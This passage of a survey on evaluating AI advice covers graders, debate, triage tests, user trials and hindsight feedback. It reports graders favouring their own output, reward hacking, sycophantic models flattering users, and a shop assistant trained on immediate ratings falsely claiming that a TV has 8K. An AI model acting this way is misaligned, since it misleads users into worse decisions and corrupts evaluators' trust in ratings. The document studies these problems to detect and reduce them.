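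Adding a second automated grader helps less than one might hope, because it often makes the same errors as the first. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran several graders on 5,003 items that people had already marked. Where the marks were on a scale, the graders agreed more with one another than with the people. The language models repeated 96% of one cheap grader's most confident errors, although independent errors would have coincided only about half the time. More expensive models repeated them too. Some of these "errors" may reflect unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, but an evaluator still can't treat three agreeing graders as three independent judgments.

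Graders also favour replies from their own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three in the worst case. Showing the names made the bias slightly smaller, so it probably comes from style or from shared standards for what a good answer contains. The physicians' review was incomplete, so the study doesn't show whose ranking was closer to an expert's.

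Precise criteria don't stop AI graders from favouring their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used programming tasks in which software can check every criterion. GPT-5 graded these very accurately but was still 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of an unrelated model. On HealthBench, where the criteria leave more room for judgement, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that deduct points and those about emergency referrals were especially vulnerable, which is worrying because they are meant to catch dangerous advice. In a separate test with checkable instructions, a majority vote of five graders from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

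### Opposing arguments and written critiques

A reviewer who can't judge advice directly may still be able to judge an argument about it. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. Ideally, each model will expose the other's false claims.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment using questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and two copies of a model each defended one of them over three rounds. Software marked the quotations that really appeared in the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

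| Judge | No help | One-sided adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive made model judges more accurate, but making the lone adviser more persuasive made them less accurate. The second result is more troubling for assistants, because a user normally hears only one side. The debate result also depended on a text that contained the answer and on quotations that the judge could trust, and someone deciding whether to change careers has no such text.

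*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments in which the judge could see the whole problem. One model solved a programming task or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single written critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

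People can't always check a problem step by step. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a one-sided adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

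The improvement is real, but people still did only modestly better than a coin toss. The two groups finished about nine points apart, which could well be chance with roughly a hundred people per experiment. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance.

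Written critiques can also be wrong. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a trial at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors, but they also found the AI reviews more likely to exaggerate minor problems, and 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught. A reviewer can therefore best use a critique to decide what to check.

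Critiques may also help when developers use a grader to train an assistant. The assistant can learn to produce replies that score well without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), adding a critique before the grader's verdict reduced reward hacking compared with using a grader alone.

### Consistency checks

An evaluator who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice when two answers contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such contradictions in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would sometimes get worse over time, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony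 to the defendant's criminal record.

An evaluator can change a detail that should not matter and see whether the advice changes, as Wu and colleagues did with their NOHARM variants. The evaluator first needs good grounds for calling the detail irrelevant. Even then, a changed recommendation isn't always an error. If two minivans suit a family equally well, an assistant can recommend one today and the other tomorrow without contradicting itself, as long as it doesn't say that each is better than the other.

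Evaluators can test graders the same way, including with changes that *should* alter the verdict. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues paired long medical replies with unrelated questions, and the replies still kept high scores.

Another kind of check compares answers to related questions. Suppose a shop owner wants more profit and asks whether to open on Sundays. The evaluator asks the assistant three times, in separate conversations, and changes only what the owner knows about the coming summer:

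| What the owner knows | Estimated change in monthly profit | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| The summer will be dry | +$300 | Open |
| The summer will be wet | +$100 | Open |
| Nothing about the weather | −$50 | Stay closed |

If every summer is either dry or wet, and *p* is the probability of a dry one, the third estimate should be

300p + 100(1 − p)

This lies between $100 and $300 for any value of *p*. At least one of the three estimates must be wrong, and the evaluator can see this without knowing anything about shops.

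Contradictions also give a minimum error rate. If an evaluator asks 100 separate pairs of questions and the answers contradict each other in 20 pairs, at least 20 of the 200 answers (10%) are wrong. The true rate could be far higher, because two wrong answers can agree.

The check also doesn't show which answer is wrong. Suppose that opening on Sundays in a wet summer would really lose $200 a month, and that the chance of a dry summer is 30%. The expected change is then 0.3 × 300 − 0.7 × 200, or −$50, so the third answer was right and the second was wrong. A developer who noticed the contradiction might instead change the third answer to 0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 100, or +$160. The assistant would then pass the check, but the owner would lose money on average by following its advice.

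## Set cases with an agreed right answer, with and without a human user

Evaluators can identify which particular answers are wrong by writing the case themselves and agreeing on the right answer before any assistant sees it. A set case of this kind specifies the user's goal, the facts, the options and the best choice. Whoever writes the case also decides what can be known, so set cases are well suited to testing whether advice is correct given the evidence. They can't show which choice would lead to the best result, because no real patient or buyer experiences the outcome.

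### Agreeing on the answer

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, an assistant for consumers' health questions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it on triage, which means deciding how soon a person needs care. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values. The assistant had four options: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Physicians decided the right answer for each case, supported by 85 citations of clinical guidelines.

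A set case has a right answer only if it includes every detail on which the best choice depends. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-centimetre growth found by chance in a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best if the patient is unlikely to come back, and a later one if the health system can make sure the patient returns. A patient who is reluctant to have an invasive procedure might have a scan instead, and one with a short life expectancy might only have the growth watched.

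Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced this figure to 64 replies to variants of just four cases. Two cases described worsening asthma and accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

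Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the original cases to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They kept the medical facts the same and changed only the wording of the case and the form of the answer. For the same four emergencies, the error rate varied threefold:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies given too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
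| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient would put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| As a patient would put it | Free text | 50% |

The replies behind the 50% figure told patients to be seen the same day and often listed signs that would mean going straight to the emergency department. The four-point scale has no level for such advice, so the automated graders classed it as "within 24–48 hours". Letter answers don't always score better than free text, though. On another asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text replies but never when it had to pick a letter.

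The answer key was also open to dispute. A physician reviewed 15 contested replies, and the level of care the physician would have chosen was among the accepted answers for only six. Some of the apparent errors were therefore disagreements between doctors.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so none of this shows that its triage advice is correct. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* describes an asthma case in which the assistant identified early warning signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. Its explanation was sound, but the signs it had identified made the advice to wait wrong.

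Set cases can also penalise an assistant for behaving sensibly. The original test required ChatGPT Health to choose an option even if it would normally ask a question first. When the six models replied in free text, 60% of their replies made more urgent care conditional on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. A test that allows only one reply scores these as final answers. *CARE-Bench* (2026), another collection of triage cases, partly solves this problem because the right answer in some of its cases is to ask for the missing information and give brief safety precautions.

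### Products with several right answers

Triage has only a few options, but a car buyer can choose from hundreds, and several may suit the buyer equally well. Hallak and colleagues therefore check the steps that lead to a recommendation. Advice for the family that needs six seats for at most $20,000, and that would also like low running costs, could fail at any of six stages:

| Stage | Example of a failure |
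|---|---|
| Reading the request | The assistant overlooks the budget |
| Adding beliefs | It presents its own assumption as something the family said |
| Setting requirements | It notes six passengers, then looks for cars with five seats |
| Listing candidates | It names no car that meets both requirements |
| Filtering | It rules out a suitable minivan |
| Choosing | It picks the car with higher running costs for no good reason |

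An evaluator can check the number of seats and the price against a vehicle's specifications. The last stage needs more judgement, because a family may reasonably accept higher running costs for more space.

Hallak and colleagues applied part of this scheme to seven models, using 800 requests for car advice that people had posted on Reddit in 2019. In 149 of them, the buyer required a particular drivetrain or transmission. Each model answered each of these 149 requests three times, which gave 3,129 replies to check against official records and manufacturers' specifications. The researchers confirmed that 356 recommendations met the requirement and 34 broke it. They could not settle the other 2,739, mostly because the reply did not identify an exact version of the car or the records did not cover it.

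They also measured how often each model recommended a car that people had named in reply to the original post:

| Model | Confirmed violations in 447 replies | Matched the top-rated car | Matched any car named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 6.8% | 24.8% |
| Claude Opus | 0 | 6.5% | 24.0% |
| Llama-70B | 6 | 6.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen-80B | 3 | 5.2% | 23.2% |
| Nemotron-49B | 3 | 6.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama-8B | 5 | 5.6% | 21.3% |
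| Mistral-14B | 17 | 5.5% | 20.8% |

Mistral-14B broke a stated requirement at least 17 times, yet its matching scores are close to those of the two models with no confirmed violation. The scores are low for every model, but this is not alarming in itself because the Reddit replies are not an answer key. The typical post had only five replies, and the software that extracted car names from them also picked up cars that people had advised against. Hallak and colleagues warn that whether a car matches the replies does not show whether it suits the buyer.

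In a further test, the researchers showed each model its own pick beside one from Reddit, without saying where either came from. Six models preferred the Reddit pick in 1.9% to 6.5% of comparisons, counting only choices that held when the order was reversed. This is weak evidence that the models' own picks were better, since a model may make the same mistake when it compares two cars as when it first recommends one. Llama-8B had the lowest rate, but in a quarter of its comparisons it chose whichever car came first.

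A set case can also reveal its answer by accident. Hallak and colleagues offered models one product from the online replies and four popular alternatives. The models picked the product from the replies more often once they had seen the buyer's request, but a rule that always chose the least popular product, without reading the request, did better than every model. The improvement therefore may not show that the models were using the request. A separate test offered one product that people had labelled an exact match for a search and three they had labelled irrelevant. Claude chose correctly 73.6% of the time and GPT-5 70.2%, against 25% by chance. Shortened product titles and mistaken labels may explain some of the misses.

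### Keeping to the stated goal

Evaluators can also specify the goal and the main obstacle without specifying the best reply. Ariel and Laban did this in 230 scenarios about topics such as health, money, work and housing. They scored 4,134 replies from 18 models on three scales from 0 to 3, without knowing which model had written each reply. The first scale measures goal fidelity, from 0 for a reply that abandons the user's goal to 3 for one that offers substantial help the user can act on. The second measures whether the reply recognises the obstacle. The third measures goal displacement, with 3 for a reply that offers almost nothing beyond reassurance.

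Ariel and Laban never average the scales. Suppose a user asks how to apply for a training programme but is past its age limit. One reply explains the application in detail and ignores the limit, so it gets 3 for goal fidelity and 0 for feasibility. Another points out the limit but offers only a thin alternative, so it gets 1 for goal fidelity and 2 for feasibility. Both average 1.5, but only a user who followed the first reply would be certain to be rejected.

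A reply counts as answering a different goal if the two raters' marks on the third scale average at least 2. In the 130 scenarios with a hard obstacle, OpenAI's newer models did this much less often than its older ones. The rate fell from 17.0% for GPT-4o to 0.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 32.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 2.3% for GPT-5.4-mini. The three smallest open models, which anyone can download and run, had a combined rate of 23.6%.

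The models failed in different ways that a single score would hide, and not all of the failures came from too much sympathy. GPT-4o-mini went wrong in 52.3% of the scenarios where a calm user had an unworkable plan, but in only 12.3% of those where the user was also distressed. Llama 3 8B did the reverse, going wrong in 21.5% and 53.8% of them. DeepSeek-V3 never neglected a practical goal, but when users wanted only comfort, it offered unrequested solutions 22.9% of the time.

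Two outside raters recruited online scored a sample of 191 replies and agreed well with the researchers about displacement (weighted kappa of 0.82). Automated graders agreed much less with the outside raters (0.49), so Ariel and Laban use the automated graders only for screening. They also stress that advice can keep to the goal and still be wrong. An assistant that confidently recommends the wrong benefit to someone who has lost a job can get a perfect score for displacement.

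### From correct text to a correct decision

All of these tests end with the assistant's reply, but the user still has to decide what to do. The reply is correct if it recommends the right action for the situation the user described, while the decision is correct if the user chooses the right action for their actual situation. One can be correct without the other when the user leaves out an important symptom, misreads the reply or decides not to follow it.

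*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs with and without a human user on the same cases. Three doctors revised ten scenarios until they agreed on the best action in each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details, as a real patient's story would.

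The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them by chance to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or trusted websites. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose one of five actions and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

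| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used them did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases. These participants were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

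The models may have slightly improved or worsened the result for actions without the trial detecting it. With 600 responses per group and success rates near 43%, a trial can reliably detect only a gap of about eight percentage points or more. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The 94.9% that the models reached alone isn't a realistic target for an assistant with a real user, because the models received a complete case that doctors had written.

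### Where the information was lost

Some participants never told the model all the relevant details in their scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the participant's first message was incomplete in 16. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

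Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o could have asked the other participant about this. Even without that detail, the symptoms could have meant meningitis, so staying at home was poor advice.

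More information was lost between the model's reply and the participant's answer. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of its users named one. So in roughly a third of conversations or more, the user was shown a relevant condition but did not include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants named at the end, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

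A simple formula shows why this matters:

share of correct decisions = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Here *a* is the share of advice that is correct, *f* is the share of advised people who follow it (the following rate), and *b* is the share of those who don't follow it who still choose correctly. The formula assumes that people follow good and bad advice equally often. If *a* is 80%, *f* is 50% and *b* is 40%, then 60% of decisions are correct. Raising *a* to 90% brings the total to 65%, while raising *f* to 80% instead brings it to 72%. But if the advice were correct less often than people's own choices, raising *f* would lower the total.

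### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human users would have predicted the results with them. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from a standard set of medical exam questions. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

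They also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, which described symptoms to one of the three models and then answered the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the human results.

Results from simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than another, people scored, on average, only two or three points higher for choosing an action and no higher for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios.

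The likely reason is that simulated patients behave too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. People varied much more. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one held back information to test the model. Before using simulated patients, an evaluator would have to show that they leave out the same details and ignore the same advice as people do.

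### Whether the results hold for newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now old models, so their percentages should not be applied to today's assistants. No published trial appears to have repeated the design with the leading models of 2026. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registration of a much larger trial, in which 6,360 people used either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial ended in July 2025, but its results do not seem to have been published.

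Tests of newer models without users can't fill the gap, and their results are mixed. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 triage cases, ten times each. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six more recent models, which gave an accepted answer in 81.8% of cases with the original wording and format, but the two sets of cases differ too much for the results to be compared.

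Newer assistants could reduce the loss of information by asking more questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 participants preferred an assistant that first asked about their circumstances to the model it was built on. But the study didn't measure whether they made better decisions. Better questions also wouldn't help users who receive the right advice and don't act on it.

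### Physicians as users

Professional users should lose less, since they know which details matter and can judge a suggestion. Goh and colleagues tested 92 US physicians between November 2023 and April 2024 on five cases based on real patients. The questions were mostly about what to do next, such as which test to order or how to treat the patient. The physicians received the information in stages, as they would in a clinic. The researchers randomly chose which physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Graders scored the written answers against a rubric that experts had agreed on.

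Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%. After allowing for differences between physicians and cases, the gain was 6.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.2. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so the physicians who used it did about as well as the model, unlike the members of the public in the Oxford trial. GPT-4 alone answered each case only five times, so this comparison is rough, and the data would fit a true gap of as much as seven or eight points in either direction. GPT-4 also earned under half the points, which left physicians less room to fall short of it than in Wu and colleagues' study, where the models were stronger and the physicians did fall short.

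Part of the gain came from longer answers, which tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but adjusting for time alone left a gain of 5.4 points. The finding does not depend on the particular graders, since *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reproduced it by rescoring the answers with an automated grader. That grader used the same rubric, however, so any fault in the rubric would have carried over.

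Like ClinConsensus, that rubric deducted no points for harmful advice, so Goh and colleagues had the answers rated for possible harm. The share of answers that could have caused severe harm was 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. GPT-4 helped physicians list more of the right steps, but there is no sign that it helped them avoid the most dangerous steps.

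## Ratings by users, before and after the result is known

Users live with the consequences of the advice, unlike the physicians who write an answer key, and they know things about their own lives that no reviewer knows. Their ratings are also easy to collect, since pressing a thumbs-up button takes little effort. Developers use these ratings to compare assistants and to train them.

Users normally rate advice as soon as they have read it, before they know whether it works. For example, a woman preparing for a licensing exam can't yet know whether the recommended course will help her pass. Her rating is a forecast, based largely on what the assistant has just told her. Suppose one assistant truthfully says that course A has a 70% pass rate, while another says that course B has a 90% pass rate when the real figure is 50%. If she believes whichever assistant she talks to, the false claim will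 please her more. An expert reviewer is also forecasting, but knows something about the subject beyond what the reply says.

### Replies to people seeking advice online

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) compared advice from people and language models on 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, the researchers collected the top-rated comment, another well-rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters had jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, fitness coaching, counselling and human resources. Each rated all four replies to two posts without knowing who had written each reply. They rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with six statements, including that the reply was likely to be effective, that it was clear and thorough, and that it aimed more to please than to guide.

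The raters preferred both models to the Reddit comments. They also scored GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on every quality except the tendency to please, where GPT-5 did slightly better. This is surprising because GPT-5 was newer and did better on general tests of ability. Ratings alone can't show whether GPT-4o gave better advice about self-discipline or was better at making advice look good. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived quality, not what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

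The raters also ranked the four replies twice, first by overall effectiveness and then by long-term benefit, imagining that the person followed each reply for the next few months. GPT-4o and GPT-5 ranked about the same on overall effectiveness, and GPT-4o ranked higher on long-term benefit. This is weak evidence that the wording of the question mattered, because neither gap was statistically significant.

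In a follow-up with 49 raters and 25 of the posts, the top-ranked replies again depended on the question asked. This time all the replies were edited versions of the top Reddit comments or of GPT-4o's replies. Reddit comments improved by a language model ranked first for overall effectiveness, but GPT-4o replies improved in the same way ranked first for long-term benefit. The improved Reddit comments averaged 317 words, compared with 113 for the originals, so length may have raised their effectiveness ratings. Anyone who reports that people "preferred" one adviser should therefore give the exact question the raters answered.

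For the long-term question, raters had to imagine that the person followed the advice consistently, but also consider whether the person would stay motivated. A rater who assumed that the person would follow a demanding plan could therefore rank it higher than a rater who doubted that they would.

### What someone wants now and what would help later

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, distinguished more sharply between advice that appeals immediately and advice that helps later. They found that leading models answer almost every personal problem with reassurance, while people sometimes challenge the person asking or just give practical instructions. They trained a small open model, Olmo-3-7B, to vary its approach, and asked people with experience of giving advice to rank the replies in two ways. For "immediate preference", raters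 predicted which reply the person would most want now, emphasizing comfort and relief. For "longer-term help", they chose the reply that would best help the person make progress, even if it was less comforting.

The researchers preregistered the first experiment, filing their plan before they collected data. After exclusions, 178 raters each ranked six replies to each of four situations. Models trained to imitate human replies beat the original model only 23–25% of the time on immediate preference and 25–26% on longer-term help. Imitation training had made the models more likely to challenge people, but much of the challenge was cynical, and the raters did not expect it to do good later either. The experiment fell well short of the 300 participants planned, but the smaller sample is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the models.

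In a second, exploratory experiment, 159 other raters gave different answers to the two questions. One model in the experiment had first learned which approach suited a situation and then practised giving better replies. It beat the original model in 49.5% of rankings for immediate preference and 56.3% for longer-term help. The gap was 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 11.0), so the raters did distinguish between advice they liked immediately and advice they thought would help in the longer term.

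They also rated the new model's advice as more likely to leave someone worse off, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. This is consistent with the ranking, since frank advice can help most people and badly hurt a few. The automated graders in the same project had predicted that the new model would do less harm than the original.

Both answers are predictions. The raters guessed what a stranger would want and how that stranger would fare, usually from a single post, and nobody checked whether they were right. Asking raters about later benefit can lead them to give comfort less weight, but it gives them no evidence of whether the advice will work.

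### Flattery

An assistant can get a high rating by agreeing with the user. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also measured the effect of sycophantic replies in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants.

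In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model set up either to endorse the user or not to.

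After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's replies higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that flattery raised the average quality rating by 9%, or about half a point on a seven-point scale in the live conversations.

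Nobody had established who was right in these real conflicts, so some of the flattered participants may have had good reason not to apologise. But because the models were assigned at random, the difference in ratings must come from how they replied. So if users rate one assistant half a point above another, an evaluator can't tell from the ratings whether its advice is better or merely more agreeable.

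### Asking again after the outcome

Users' early ratings may be unreliable because users can't foresee the results of the advice. One remedy is to ask for ratings later, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call hindsight feedback. Real outcomes can take years, and it would be wrong to expose people to bad ones for the sake of a rating, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes and showed them to the rater before asking for a rating.

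Their main test was a simulated shop that offers three versions of a product. The customer needs one particular feature and may also want the lowest price. The shop's assistant can see the full list of features, but the customer has to ask. The customer's purchase then receives a score, which Liang and colleagues call true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
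- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

In one case the customer needs a television with 8K resolution:

| Option | Price | 8K resolution | Score if bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 if it lacks 8K |
| C | $1,438 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |

An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K and was the cheapest, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained with simulated outcomes recommended C.

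Liang and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities. The foresight value of advice is how well the user expects things to go after reading it. The hindsight value is how well they can be expected to go according to a model of the world that the advice has not influenced. In simplified form,

foresight value = Σ b(s | reply) × U(d, s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(d, s)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, such as "B has 8K", and *d* is what the user decides to do after reading the reply. U(d, s) is the worth of that decision if *s* is true. b(s | reply) is the user's belief in *s* after reading the reply, and P(s) is the probability of *s* in the model of the world. An adviser can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes, whether or not the belief is true, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better decision.

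Suppose 20% of televisions with a listing like B's have 8K. If the assistant says that B has it and the customer fully believes this, buying B has a foresight value of 1. Its hindsight value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1), or −0.6. An honest assistant would say that B's resolution is unknown and recommend C. C scores 1 if B lacks 8K and 1,010 / 1,438, or 0.70, if B has it, so its foresight and hindsight values are both 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 1, or 0.94. A customer who rates by foresight will slightly prefer the false claim, even though it leads to a far worse purchase.

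### What training on each kind of rating did

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shop assistants. A larger Llama model played the customer: it talked to the assistant, decided what to buy and compared the service with that of another shop. In one version it judged the service straight after the conversation. In the other it first learned whether its purchase had the required feature. For one of the assistants, the results after training were as follows, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

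| Basis of training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated outcomes from a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility. The customers ended up almost perfectly satisfied, although they would have been better off buying nothing. Their average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought a product without the required feature, since only those products have a negative score. Training on simulated outcomes left customers less satisfied but led them to make better purchases. The researchers found the same pattern in simulations of restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing an online course.

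These ratings came from a language model, and simulated users can differ from real ones, as Bean and colleagues found with simulated patients. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people in ten scenarios, with 30 people for each, and it preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten. This result is encouraging, but it is also compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%.

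They also tested the trained assistants on 200 people recruited online, each randomly assigned to one assistant. Participants were told which feature the product had to have, asked the assistant about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

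| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have judged the two assistants equally good, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. The participants spent none of their own money and had been told which feature to want, so the percentages may not carry over to real shopping. But the test didn't depend on a simulated customer's opinion, and its result agreed with that of the simulations.

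### Does the simulation have to be accurate?

Liang and colleagues argue that even a flawed simulation removes the incentive to mislead, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. Their results in the shop support this. When they replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own, much weaker model, utility dropped only from 0.18 to 0.12, far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

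The argument has a limit, though. Suppose that no product in the shop has the required feature. An honest assistant says so, the customer buys nothing, and the score is 0. If the assistant lies, the customer buys a product that lacks the feature. Let *e* be the probability that the simulator wrongly reports that the product has it, in which case the purchase appears to score 1. The average simulated score for lying is then

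e × 1 + (1 − e) × (−1) = 2e − 1

With an error rate of 20% this is −0.6, so training discourages lying. Above 50% it is positive, and training rewards lying. A flawed simulation therefore removes the incentive merely to raise the user's hopes, but an assistant can still gain by steering people towards choices the simulator overrates. In a shop, the evaluator can check the simulator against a list of features. No such list exists for someone deciding whether to change careers, and a simulator that reproduces a popular misconception about careers could be wrong about the same choice every time.

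The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues give a limit on the error from stopping after *N* steps when comparing two advisers:

maximum error = γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

*R* is the gap between the best and worst possible result of a single step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much less each step counts than the one before. If *R* is 1 and γ is 0.9, the error can be as large as 3.1 after ten simulated steps but only 0.05 after fifty. The formula applies only if the simulated steps are correct. In the bypass case, a short simulation would mislead just as a one-year study would.

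### What users can't see in hindsight

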